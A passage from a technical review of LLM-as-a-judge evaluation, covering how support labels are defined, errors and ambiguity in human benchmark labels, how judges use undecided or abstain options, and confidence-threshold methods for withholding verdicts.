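In other studies, "partially supported" describes an answer that leaves something out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, a 2026 paper by Zhang at Berkeley, compares ways of prompting a judge that checks answers against a reference. Suppose the reference lists four winners of a prize and the answer correctly names two. The judge is supposed to label this "partially supported", but under the definition of factual consistency the answer is consistent, because both names are correct.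 "Partially supported" would therefore have to become "true" for this study and "false" for the clinical one.

Which prompt looked better also depended on what the label meant. One prompt told the judge to list the answer's claims and check each against the reference, and another gave it a rubric that mentioned completeness. On ASQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, Zhang made the partial answers by cutting the list of correct answers in half. All four judges were more accurate with the rubric, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. With the claim-by-claim prompt, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16 percent of the partial answers as partial, presumably because it checked each claim and found nothing wrong.

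Zhang then labelled 60 items by hand with a looser standard of completeness, and the ranking of the prompts reversed for every judge. Sixty items from one annotator are weak evidence about which prompt is better in general, but the reversal shows that researchers need to read a label's definition before they map it to true or false.

### How often human labels are in doubt

Researchers usually test a judge against human labels and assume that each label is right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Each item had a document, a statement and a label, either "attributable" or "not attributable". A statement was labelled "not attributable" if the document contradicted it or didn't address it.

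Four language models first judged every item and explained their verdicts. When at least one model disagreed with the human label, three model judges examined the explanation for completeness, logic and soundness. If all three approved, the item went to two human annotators. This left 344 items, which took about four minutes each to read. The annotators found 117 wrong labels (6.7 percent of the collection), 159 ambiguous items (9.1 percent) and 68 errors by the models.

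These rates are minimums because nobody reread the other 1,405 items. A language model had also already filtered the collection, reading the statements without the documents and removing about 42 percent as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." That figure may overstate the rate of ambiguity, since some of those statements may have been clear to a reader who had the document.

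Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous items by the main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect information in the document | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name and the document does not |
| Language | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning |
| Outside knowledge | 20.1% | The reader must know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
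| Numbers | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Much of this ambiguity comes from the instructions rather than the texts. A rule on rounding would settle many of the disputes about numbers, and a rule on names would settle disputes about a missing full name, as in the claim about the bacon thrown at a mosque. About 2.7 percent of the items in the collection contain ambiguous language, which no such rule can settle.

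VeriGray, the dataset that Ding and colleagues built using their classes, has a similar pattern. Two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by language models. About 74 percent were supported, and 15 percent were fabricated or contradicted the source. Another 9 percent were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1 percent were Ambiguous. In a typical Out-Dependent case, the source reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is a paraphrase to readers who know that the winner gets a green jacket, but it looks unsupported to others.

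For these sentences, the right binary label depends on how much outside knowledge the judge may use. The claim about the Masters is inconsistent if the judge may use only the source, but consistent if it may also use common knowledge and that includes facts about golf trophies. Few benchmarks specify what is allowed, so when Ding and colleagues score judges with two labels, they leave out the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences and measure accuracy only on those with a clear answer.

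Doubtful labels can change how judges rank. Seo and colleagues made two collections from their items. ClearFacts has the corrected labels and no ambiguous items, while GrayFacts has only the ambiguous items, with their original labels. They scored nine models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Before the clean-up, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second with 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. On ClearFacts, MiniCheck ranked fifth with 81.2, behind o1 with 85.4.

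MiniCheck had the highest score on GrayFacts, 30.9, while o1 scored 9.4. Random guessing would score about 50, so all the models mostly contradicted the labels. These scores are a poor measure of skill, because GrayFacts includes only items whose labels some model had already contradicted with a convincing explanation. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks follow different conventions for doubtful cases. A model whose answers match those conventions would score higher on the original collection without being better at reading documents.

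### When both answers are reasonable

In forced choice, a rater must pick either "true" or "false", even if both seem reasonable. The alternative is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The answers a rater marks for an item are called the response set. For the claim about 2019, a careful rater's response set contains both "true" and "false".

Forced choices don't show how many raters find both answers reasonable. Suppose seven out of ten people call the 2019 claim true and three call it false. All ten may be convinced of their answer. Or four may be convinced that the claim is true, while the other six find both answers reasonable and split evenly. The totals are seven and three either way, so collecting more forced choices wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

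People and judges may also settle such cases differently, and comparing their answers can then favor the wrong judge. Suppose people and two judges check 100 claims. Sixty are clearly consistent, 20 clearly inconsistent, and 20 doubtful, like the claim about 2019. When people have to choose, they call the doubtful claims consistent. Judge A understands every claim just as people do but calls the doubtful ones inconsistent. Judge B also calls the doubtful claims consistent but misses 10 of the 20 clear inconsistencies.

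| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims called inconsistent | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | – | 80% | 90% |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | – | 100% | 90% |

A researcher who compares forced choices would select judge B, the only one that made real mistakes. Judge A ranks higher when response sets are compared. Judge A's user would also learn which 20 claims are doubtful and could decide whether to delete them, keep them or have someone read them.

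Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed 31 percent worse than judges selected with response sets. The existing human ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets under a range of assumptions. The loss in a particular study depends on how often its raters see two reasonable answers, which few studies have recorded.

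A precisely defined third label can serve much the same purpose as a response set. For example, "Choose this if both true and false are reasonable" separates raters who accept both answers from raters who accept only one. "Cannot decide" is too vague, because a rater may also choose it when the source doesn't address the claim or the text is too difficult.

### A written default

Researchers can also leave out the undecided option and tell the judge what to do when in doubt. In the clinical study, a judge that can't decide between two verdicts must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The prompt adds, "Only for a true toss-up, not as a general bias." This rule is narrower than the instruction in *Averaging Bias* to mark a sentence as not faithful when in doubt, since a judge can have some doubt about a claim and still favor one verdict.

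A default makes doubtful claims comparable if people and judges all follow it. In the example with 100 claims, people and both judges would call the 20 doubtful claims inconsistent. Judge A would agree with people on all 100 claims and judge B on 90, so the researcher would select the better judge without collecting response sets. But if only the judges get the default, they will disagree with the human labels on these claims however well they read. Most benchmarks already have their human labels, and the annotators may not have followed the default that a researcher adds to the prompt.

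The number of inconsistent claims would also rise from 20 to 40, and the result would not show that half of them are merely doubtful. This may be acceptable to a company that checks drug information, because letting a false claim through does more harm than removing a sound one. It is a disadvantage when comparing two writing models, because the model with more ambiguous sentences would appear to invent more facts.

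With more than two labels, the default's effect on the score depends on how the score counts each label. In the clinical study, the default lowers only the strict score when it is unclear whether support is full or partial, and only the lenient score when it is unclear whether support is partial or absent.

A default also can't correct for a judge that isn't competent to read a text. If a weak judge is unsure about every claim that requires arithmetic, it will label them all inconsistent, and texts with many figures will score poorly even if they are accurate. An undecided label keeps these claims separate, and the researcher can still apply the default afterwards. In the example, the judge would report 20 inconsistent and 20 undecided claims, so anyone could calculate the rate under either policy. This only works if the judge uses the undecided label for the claims it is unsure about.

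## How judges use an undecided option when they have one

Judges often fail to abstain (choose an undecided label) on the items they are likely to get wrong. In some experiments they hardly ever abstain, even where human experts do. In others they abstain on a third of the questions that have a definite answer.

### Judges that rarely abstain

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine language models grade the same answers. The questions came from German medical flashcards, each a sentence with one missing term. Five models each filled the gap in 3,800 of them, which gave 19,000 answers to label "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The raters could also see the flashcard's own answer. "Abstain" meant that the rater lacked the medical expertise to judge the answer with confidence.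 An enforced schema limited the judges to the three labels, so they couldn't hedge in any other way.

The physicians abstained more often on questions that they rated as harder, but most of the judges did not. These are abstention rates in percent for the four levels of difficulty:

| Rater | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68 | 4.73 | 5.97 | 13.74 |
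| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26 | 7.65 | 6.99 | 7.50 |

Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51 percent of all answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained and agreed best with the physicians, but they still made mistakes. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite label that differed from the physicians' majority on about 12 percent of the answers, roughly as often as a single physician differed from the rest.

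The comparison isn't entirely fair to the judges. Most of the physicians work in neurology departments, so they had good reason to abstain on some questions from other fields, while a model trained on general medical text may not have the same gaps in its knowledge. The judges' prompt also differed from the physicians' instructions in telling each model that it was a medically knowledgeable person with experience in grading exams. A judge that keeps to this role has little reason to abstain for lack of expertise. Philipp and colleagues didn't test the prompt without this role.

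Judges also fail to use an undecided label when their instructions tell them to. *Cherry-pick Override* tested four judges on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by annotators. The annotators had labelled all 150 "conflicting" because the evidence partly supports and partly refutes them. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but made an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three older judges labelled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

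The prompt could hardly have been clearer. It listed four situations that call for "conflicting", told the judge not to turn such a case into "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The judges still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21.3 to 48.0 percent of the claims. With a brief prompt that only named and glossed the four labels, they did so for about 60 percent. They also chose a direction for some of the 35 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The figures are percentages of claims:

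| Judge | Conflicting, detailed prompt | Conflicting, brief prompt | Not enough information, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 63.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 | 63.1 | 28.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 20.0 |

A judge might choose a direction because it overlooks the evidence on one side. To check this, the study showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts. It asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quoted passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims for which it had chosen a direction, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported both sides for only 7.5 and 11.6 percent, respectively, of the claims where a direction was correct. The other two judges failed a check of the method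 because they often found no conflict in claims they had labelled "conflicting".

The new question directs the judges' attention to the conflict, so their answers can't prove that they had noticed it when they gave their verdicts. A second experiment comes closer to proving this by having each judge first list the evidence for and against the claim, then choose a label after receiving its own list along with the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a direction for 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list contained evidence on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a direction for 33, and its list contained such evidence for 23 of them.

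Making the list helped three of the four judges, but it did not always make them better at telling conflicting claims from one-sided ones. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a direction for 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labelled 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims as "conflicting". gpt-oss-120b chose a direction for 14 fewer conflicting claims without mislabelling more of the one-sided claims.

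Some of these supposed errors may be defensible. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims to decide which ones a judge should leave as "conflicting". One picked three and the other two, with none in common. The exact rates are also unstable. When gpt-oss-120b ran on a different hosting service with the same prompt, 22 percent of its verdicts changed, and its rate on the conflicting claims was 38.8 percent instead of 48.3 percent. But neither problem can explain why judges fail to use the label far more often with the brief prompt, since the claims and their reference labels stayed the same.

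### "Unknown" in true/false questions

The opposite problem appears in logic questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked three commercial models whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of statements. This is close to a consistency check, because the statements contain everything the model needs. The test used 500 questions from FLD, a collection of computer-generated logic problems, and 500 from FOLIO, a collection written by people in ordinary language. Half of the conclusions in each set were true and half false, so "unknown" was never correct.

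When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from 79.4 to 59.5 percent. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The name of the option made little difference. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked like "Unknown", and even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's response read, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions, not genuine uncertainty. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because an unsure model that sees a third option with no other apparent use may choose it out of uncertainty.

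Their removal test is better evidence. They took the questions on which a model had abstained and asked them again with only "True" and "False" as options. The models were right 66.1 percent of the time, although pure guessing would give about 50 percent. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of these questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy r in the rerun is then

r = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2r − 1

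With r = 0.661, k is about 0.32. On this estimate, the models could have answered about a third of the questions they had declined and were guessing on the rest.

Accuracy in the rerun ranged from 52.5 to 83.4 percent, depending on the model and the collection. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the model abstained on 69.4 percent of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest case against reading abstention as genuine uncertainty, because the model had answered 61.9 percent correctly without the extra option. But a model would also reach 61.9 percent if it knew 24 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. With the option, GPT-5.4-nano gave a verdict on about 31 percent of the questions and was right on 23 percent of all questions. It seems to have declined mostly the questions it couldn't answer.

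All three models also tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong. Across the three, the verdicts they gave were right about 91 percent of the time (59.5 out of 65.5), compared with 66 percent for the declined questions in the rerun. Ling and colleagues also tested 600 questions for which "unknown" was the correct answer, and the models chose it for 85.1 percent of them. The models could therefore tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but they required too much certainty before giving a verdict.

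Repeating the question didn't resolve most abstentions. When the researchers asked the declined questions three more times with "Unknown" still available, the models abstained all three times on about two thirds of them. If each repetition had been an independent draw at the model's usual abstention rate, that share would have been about 8 percent. A majority vote over several runs would therefore keep most of the abstentions.

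Asking a model why it abstained doesn't help either. Ling and colleagues asked models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no answer. The models gave the second reason in 94.6 to 100 percent of cases, although every problem had an answer. If judges of consistency behave the same way, a judge that can't work out a median from a table may answer that the source doesn't give enough information.

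### Both errors in the same judge

A judge can abstain too rarely on some claims and too often on others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested two Qwen 3.5 judges, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 300 other claims from AVeriTeC. They could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". Each judge saw every claim twice, once with the annotators' evidence and once with only passages written for other claims on related topics. With only those passages, a careful judge should usually answer "not enough information", and the prompt forbade the judges to fill gaps from memory.

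Without the proper evidence, the smaller judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 27 of these verdicts matched the reference label. The larger judge gave a verdict on 21 claims, and 17 matched. Some of the passages may have been relevant by accident, or the models may have relied on memorized facts. A high share of correct verdicts in this condition therefore does not prove that a judge relies only on the source.

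With the proper evidence, both judges overused "not enough information". The larger one gave this answer for 151 claims, including more than half of the supported ones, as in the case of the bacon thrown at a mosque. It was right on 156 of the 300 claims overall, compared with 186 for the smaller judge. The published counts show how often each judge chose the label when it was appropriate and when it was not:

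| Judge | "Not enough information" without the proper evidence | "Not enough information" with proper evidence, where another label was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 257 of 300 (86%) | 60 of 255 (24%) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 279 of 300 (93%) | 113 of 255 (44%) |

The larger judge gained 7 points in the first column and lost 20 in the second. The 255 claims include 45 with conflicting evidence, for which "not enough information" is the wrong label but avoids choosing a side. The study places the models on one scale, from deciding often to deciding rarely. A judge that decides less often makes fewer unsupported decisions, but it isn't necessarily better at recognizing which claims the evidence settles.

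An instruction can change how often a single judge avoids choosing a side. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that compare two answers and may call a tie. A tie means the answers are equally good, so it differs slightly from an undecided label, but it also lets the judge avoid choosing between them. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step in its support and displayed citations instead. Two human raters both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs.

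Zhao and colleagues then made the instructions progressively stricter about ignoring citations and other matters of presentation. The percentage of ties rose as follows:

| Judge | Choose the better answer | Ignore citation format and polish | Correctness first, support as tiebreaker | Tie if the final answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 9 | 28.5 | 89 |
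| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5 | 17 | 21 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 10 | 8 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

The last instruction tells the judge to call a tie even if the answers differ in how well they support their conclusion. The judges mostly followed it, so the problem is the instruction. In a smaller test with Claude and 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, one rewording of the third instruction produced no ties, while a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced ties 100 percent of the time.

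The third instruction is more informative because it lets the judge prefer the more complete answer. Claude still called ties on 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, while the human labels included only 9 ties. Only 5 of each judge's ties were on pairs that people had also called ties. If the judges had assigned the same number of ties at random, about 4 of Claude's and 3 of DeepSeek's would have matched the human ties, so a tie from either judge was almost no evidence that people found the pair equal.

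GPT-5.5 made both kinds of error, depending on the instruction. When two answers have the same content and only one displays citations, the correct verdict is a tie. When simply asked which answer was better, GPT-5.5 called a tie on only 14.2 percent of these comparisons and preferred the answer with citations on the rest. A strict instruction raised the share of ties to 100 percent. However, a similarly strict instruction also led it to call ties on 98 percent of pairs where people saw a clear difference.

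### Which explanations hold up

The effect of instructions has the strongest support, because several experiments changed the wording while keeping the judges and items the same. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the brief prompt raised the share of conflicting claims to which judges assigned a direction by 15 to 38 points. Removing only the worked examples and the list of situations made no clear difference for GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, as long as the prompt still defined "conflicting" and told the judge to preserve conflicts. The two open-weight judges needed the fuller prompt. The paper describes the effect on false "conflicting" labels in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear how much the detailed prompt helped judges recognize conflicts and how much it only made them more willing to use the label.

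The instruction about when to use an option matters more than the option's name or position. Changing the name had little effect in the logic questions, and moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed abstention by at most 4.1 points.

Part of the contradiction between the studies comes from which items they count. On the 1,000 logic questions, every abstention is an error because "unknown" is never correct. On the 150 conflicting claims, every "supported" or "refuted" is an error, and a judge that always answered "conflicting" would score perfectly. The main items in each experiment can therefore detect only one kind of mistake. Additional items test for the other kind: the logic models missed 15 percent of the questions whose answer was "unknown", and the fact-checking judges wrongly labelled 4 to 18 percent of the one-sided claims "conflicting". The choice of items explains why the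 headline results look so different, but not why a model abstains on any particular question.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges abstain more on harder problems. In FLD, abstention rose with the number of steps in the proof (a rank correlation of 0.32), though models could abstain on more than 20 percent of problems with only one to three steps. In the medical study, most judges abstained about as often on hard questions as on easy ones. But physicians rated the difficulty of those questions and agreed poorly on which were hard, and a question that is hard for a physician may be easy for a model.

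Difficulty also can't explain why multiple-choice questions produce so few abstentions. LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, was harder than FLD for all three models when they had no extra option, yet they rarely used "Unknown" there:

| Model | FLD: accuracy without the option | FLD: abstained | LogiQA: accuracy without the option | LogiQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 42.4% | 73.4% | 3.6% |
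| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 69.4% | 50.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 38.6% | 69.7% | 7.4% |

GPT-5.4-nano got about half of the LogiQA questions wrong and abstained on one in eighteen. Lettered answers don't explain the low abstention rate, because the models abstained about as often on FLD when its options were labelled A, B and C as when they weren't.

One possible reason is that a failed attempt means something different in the two tasks. If a model finds neither a proof that the conclusion is true nor a proof that it is false, "unknown" seems to follow. In a multiple-choice question, one of the four answers usually still looks better than the others. This would also explain why longer proofs lead to more abstentions and why models attribute the failure to the problem instead of to their own limits. It would matter for consistency checks, where a judge may fail to find a supporting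 sentence in a long source and conclude that there is none. But this is a guess that Ling and colleagues didn't test. Models may also have learned to expect "unknown" in such puzzles, because both collections normally include it as a correct answer.

The meaning of the undecided label may explain the low rates in the medical study. Its judges could abstain only by admitting a lack of expertise, and the logic models almost never gave their own inability as the reason. Judges might have chosen a label such as "the reference doesn't settle this" more often. No experiment has given the same judge the same items with both definitions, so this too is a guess. There is better evidence that judges need a label that fits the case. When *Cherry-pick Override* offered its older judges only "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", a panel of three answered "supported" or "refuted" for 88.7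 percent of the conflicting claims. That fell to 18.7 percent after the study added a "conflicting" label and detailed instructions. The new instructions probably account for some of the drop.

Larger models don't consistently abstain more or less than smaller ones. The two smallest medical judges abstained most, while in the fact-checking study the 27B judge abstained much more than the 9B judge. The researchers in that study caution against attributing the difference to size, because they had developed the prompt with the smaller model and turned off reasoning for both. The judges' ranking can also change with the data. Gpt-oss-120b chose a direction more often than any other judge on one set of claims, but least often on a second set, made by combining conflicting passages from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

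Training probably affects how often a model abstains. Ling and colleagues compared versions of the Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions of the two smallest models abstained more, but the difference almost disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards a model as much for declining a hard question as for declining an impossible one. *Cherry-pick Override* cites an opposite argument, that training rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. Neither study tested its explanation by changing what a model was trained on.

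### Testing whether an abstention is useful

An abstention rate alone can't show whether a judge abstains on the right claims. To test this, researchers need to mix items that can't be decided from the source with items that have a clear answer, and use the same prompt for both. If the judge abstains equally often on both kinds, its abstentions don't indicate which items are undecidable. The logic models passed this part of the test, abstaining on 85.1 percent of the undecidable items and 34.5 percent of the decidable ones.

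If a consistency judge can answer true, false or "cannot decide", the undecidable items have to be claims whose label depends on how one reads them, not claims that the source doesn't mention. Researchers could make them in sets of three. The claim "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019" is undecidable if the source says only that the clinic treated 400 patients in its "first year". It becomes true if the source adds that the first year ended in December 2019, and false if it adds that 30 of the 400 first came in February 2020. Since the claim stays the same, differences in abstention must come from the added information. Someone should still check the items, because the two reviewers agreed poorly on which claims were truly conflicting.

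The removal test then repeats the decidable claims on which the judge abstained, with "cannot decide" removed from both the prompt and the list of labels. The judge should have as much room to reason as before, because it may only give a default answer if it is forced to answer with its first token.

Accuracy in the rerun can mislead if the abstained claims are mostly of one kind. Suppose a judge abstains on 100 decidable claims, 80 of them consistent, and answers "true" to all 100 in the rerun. It is right on 80 percent, so the formula above estimates that it knew the answer to 60 percent, though it may have known none. Its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent, and using that figure for r corrects the estimate in this case.

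If balanced accuracy in the rerun is close to 50 percent, the judge was right to abstain, and removing the option would only replace its abstentions with guesses. If accuracy is nearly as high as on the claims the judge decided the first time, the judge abstained on claims it could have decided. The logic models' accuracy fell between these two levels. Removing the option would restore their missing verdicts, but about a third of those verdicts would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable when comparing two writing models but not when checking drug information.

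## Withholding verdicts by a confidence threshold

Researchers can also use a confidence threshold, rather than the judge's own choice, to decide when to withhold a verdict. The judge answers true or false on every claim and gives a confidence score. The evaluator discards verdicts that score below the threshold, or passes those claims to a person or a stronger judge. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes both this approach and the one in which the model itself can abstain. With an undecided label, the same model predicts and abstains, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. A threshold applies to the output of an existing judge, so researchers can change it later without running the judge again, but it works well only if the confidence scores are reliable.

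### When withholding pays

The rule for setting the threshold goes back to Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Let p be the probability that a claim is consistent. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a missing verdict costs c, and a right verdict costs nothing. The expected cost is then 1 − p for "true", p for "false" and c for no verdict. The better of the two verdicts is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so withholding is cheaper when

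min(p, 1 − p) > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses this as two thresholds. The answer is "true" if p is above 1 − c, "false" if p is below c, and withheld in between. With c = 0.2, "true" requires a probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. If c is 0.5 or more, withholding is never better than answering.

When forced to answer, the logic models in the previous section were right on 66 percent of the questions they had first declined. Their error probability was therefore 0.34, and withholding all of these verdicts is better only if c is below 0.34. An evaluator should withhold them if having a person check a claim costs a tenth as much as an error. If a missing verdict is 0.4 times as bad as an error, the forced verdicts are better.

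One kind of error may also be worse than the other. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the evaluator withholds a verdict when its expected loss reaches c. Suppose the loss is 5 for accepting an inconsistent claim about a drug and 1 for rejecting a consistent one, and c is 0.2. The expected loss from answering "true" is then 5(1 − p), so "true" requires p above 0.96, while "false" still requires p below 0.2.

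All this assumes that p is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a lenient judge, the threshold could be stricter for "true" than for "false".

### Coverage and error

At a threshold t, coverage is the share of claims with a confidence of at least t, and the error rate is the share of wrong verdicts among those claims. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims. The last column counts 1 for each error and 0.2 for each withheld verdict.

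| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 128 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 38 of 700 | 5.4% | 98 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 88 of 900 | 9.8% | 108 |
| None | 100% | 130 of 1,000 | 13.0% | 130 |

The loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.85, as Chow's rule predicts. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would add 200 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and that 25 percent error rate is above c. The 300 verdicts between 0.85 and 0.95 are worth keeping because only 10 percent of them are wrong.

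An error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, because an evaluator can usually lower it by withholding more verdicts. If the confidence score didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, the error rate would stay near 13 percent at every threshold. The accepted claims are also not a random sample, so their inconsistency rate can differ from that of the whole collection, as it can after researchers drop unreadable answers.

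### Where the confidence comes from

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability of the chosen label, renormalised over the two labels. This score has the faults described earlier. Researchers can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, or run it several times and measure how often the verdicts agree.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared such scores on a different task, predicting which of two texts people prefer. Their own method, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge five times, each time with a few examples labelled by a different person, and averages the label probabilities. The results below are for GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUC again measures how well the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

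| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated number | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Simulated Annotators, random labels | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated Annotators, real labels | 0.039 | 0.755 |

The stated confidence was barely better than chance at finding errors. Examples with random labels gave most of the improvement in calibration, so much of that improvement came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

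Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, also found that the confidence numbers a judge states are useless for ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, these numbers had an AUC between 0.477 and 0.497 on three collections of paired answers, compared with 0.658 to 0.727 for label probabilities. SCOPE averages the label probabilities over both orders of the two answers, so a judge that merely favours whichever answer comes first gets a low confidence. A consistency judge sees only one claim, so there is no order to swap, but researchers could average over two wordings of the question instead.

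Comparing verdicts with human labels shows how often those above a given threshold are wrong. Jung and colleagues tested skipping this check by accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts whenever its confidence was above 0.9, with a target of 90 percent agreement with people. This met the target in only 42.0 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on 500 labelled items raised the success rate only to 47.5 percent, because a threshold that barely passes on one sample often fails on the next.

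### Trust or Escalate

The remedy is to leave a margin for chance. If w of the m accepted calibration items are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest true error rate at which w or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ. With 5 errors in 100 items and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 10.2 percent, so these items aren't enough to certify an error rate of at most 10 percent, even though the observed rate is 5 percent. With no errors, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m), so at the same δ, a limit of 10 percent requires at least 29 accepted items and a limit of 5 percent requires at least 59.

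Jung and colleagues start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step for as long as the bound stays within the permitted error rate α. For the resulting threshold λ, they prove that

P(verdict agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration items. They set δ to 0.1, so about nine in ten calibrations should succeed.

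Doubtful items then go to a stronger judge. Mistral-7B sees every pair first and passes on those below its threshold to GPT-3.5-turbo, which passes its own doubtful pairs to GPT-4-turbo. A pair gets no verdict if the last judge is unsure too. The guarantee covers the whole chain, with these results:

| Collection | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
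| ChatArena | 85% | 60.9% | 90.3% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The ChatArena results use one simulated annotator and the TL;DR result uses five. When GPT-4-turbo alone judged every ChatArena pair, it agreed with people 77.8 percent of the time. The chain cost 21.5 percent as much as GPT-4-turbo alone at the 80 percent target and 65.5 percent as much at the 85 percent target. These judges are long out of date, but the method works with any judge that has a usable confidence score.

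The withheld pairs were also harder for people. In a separate check on ChatArena, an average of 81.5 percent of annotators chose the majority answer on withheld pairs, compared with 90.2 percent on accepted ones.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the later items are drawn independently from the same population, and that the judge and prompt stay the same. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The target still held in more than 90 percent of splits. The guarantee covers only the average over all accepted items, so a small group of claims can have a far higher error rate.

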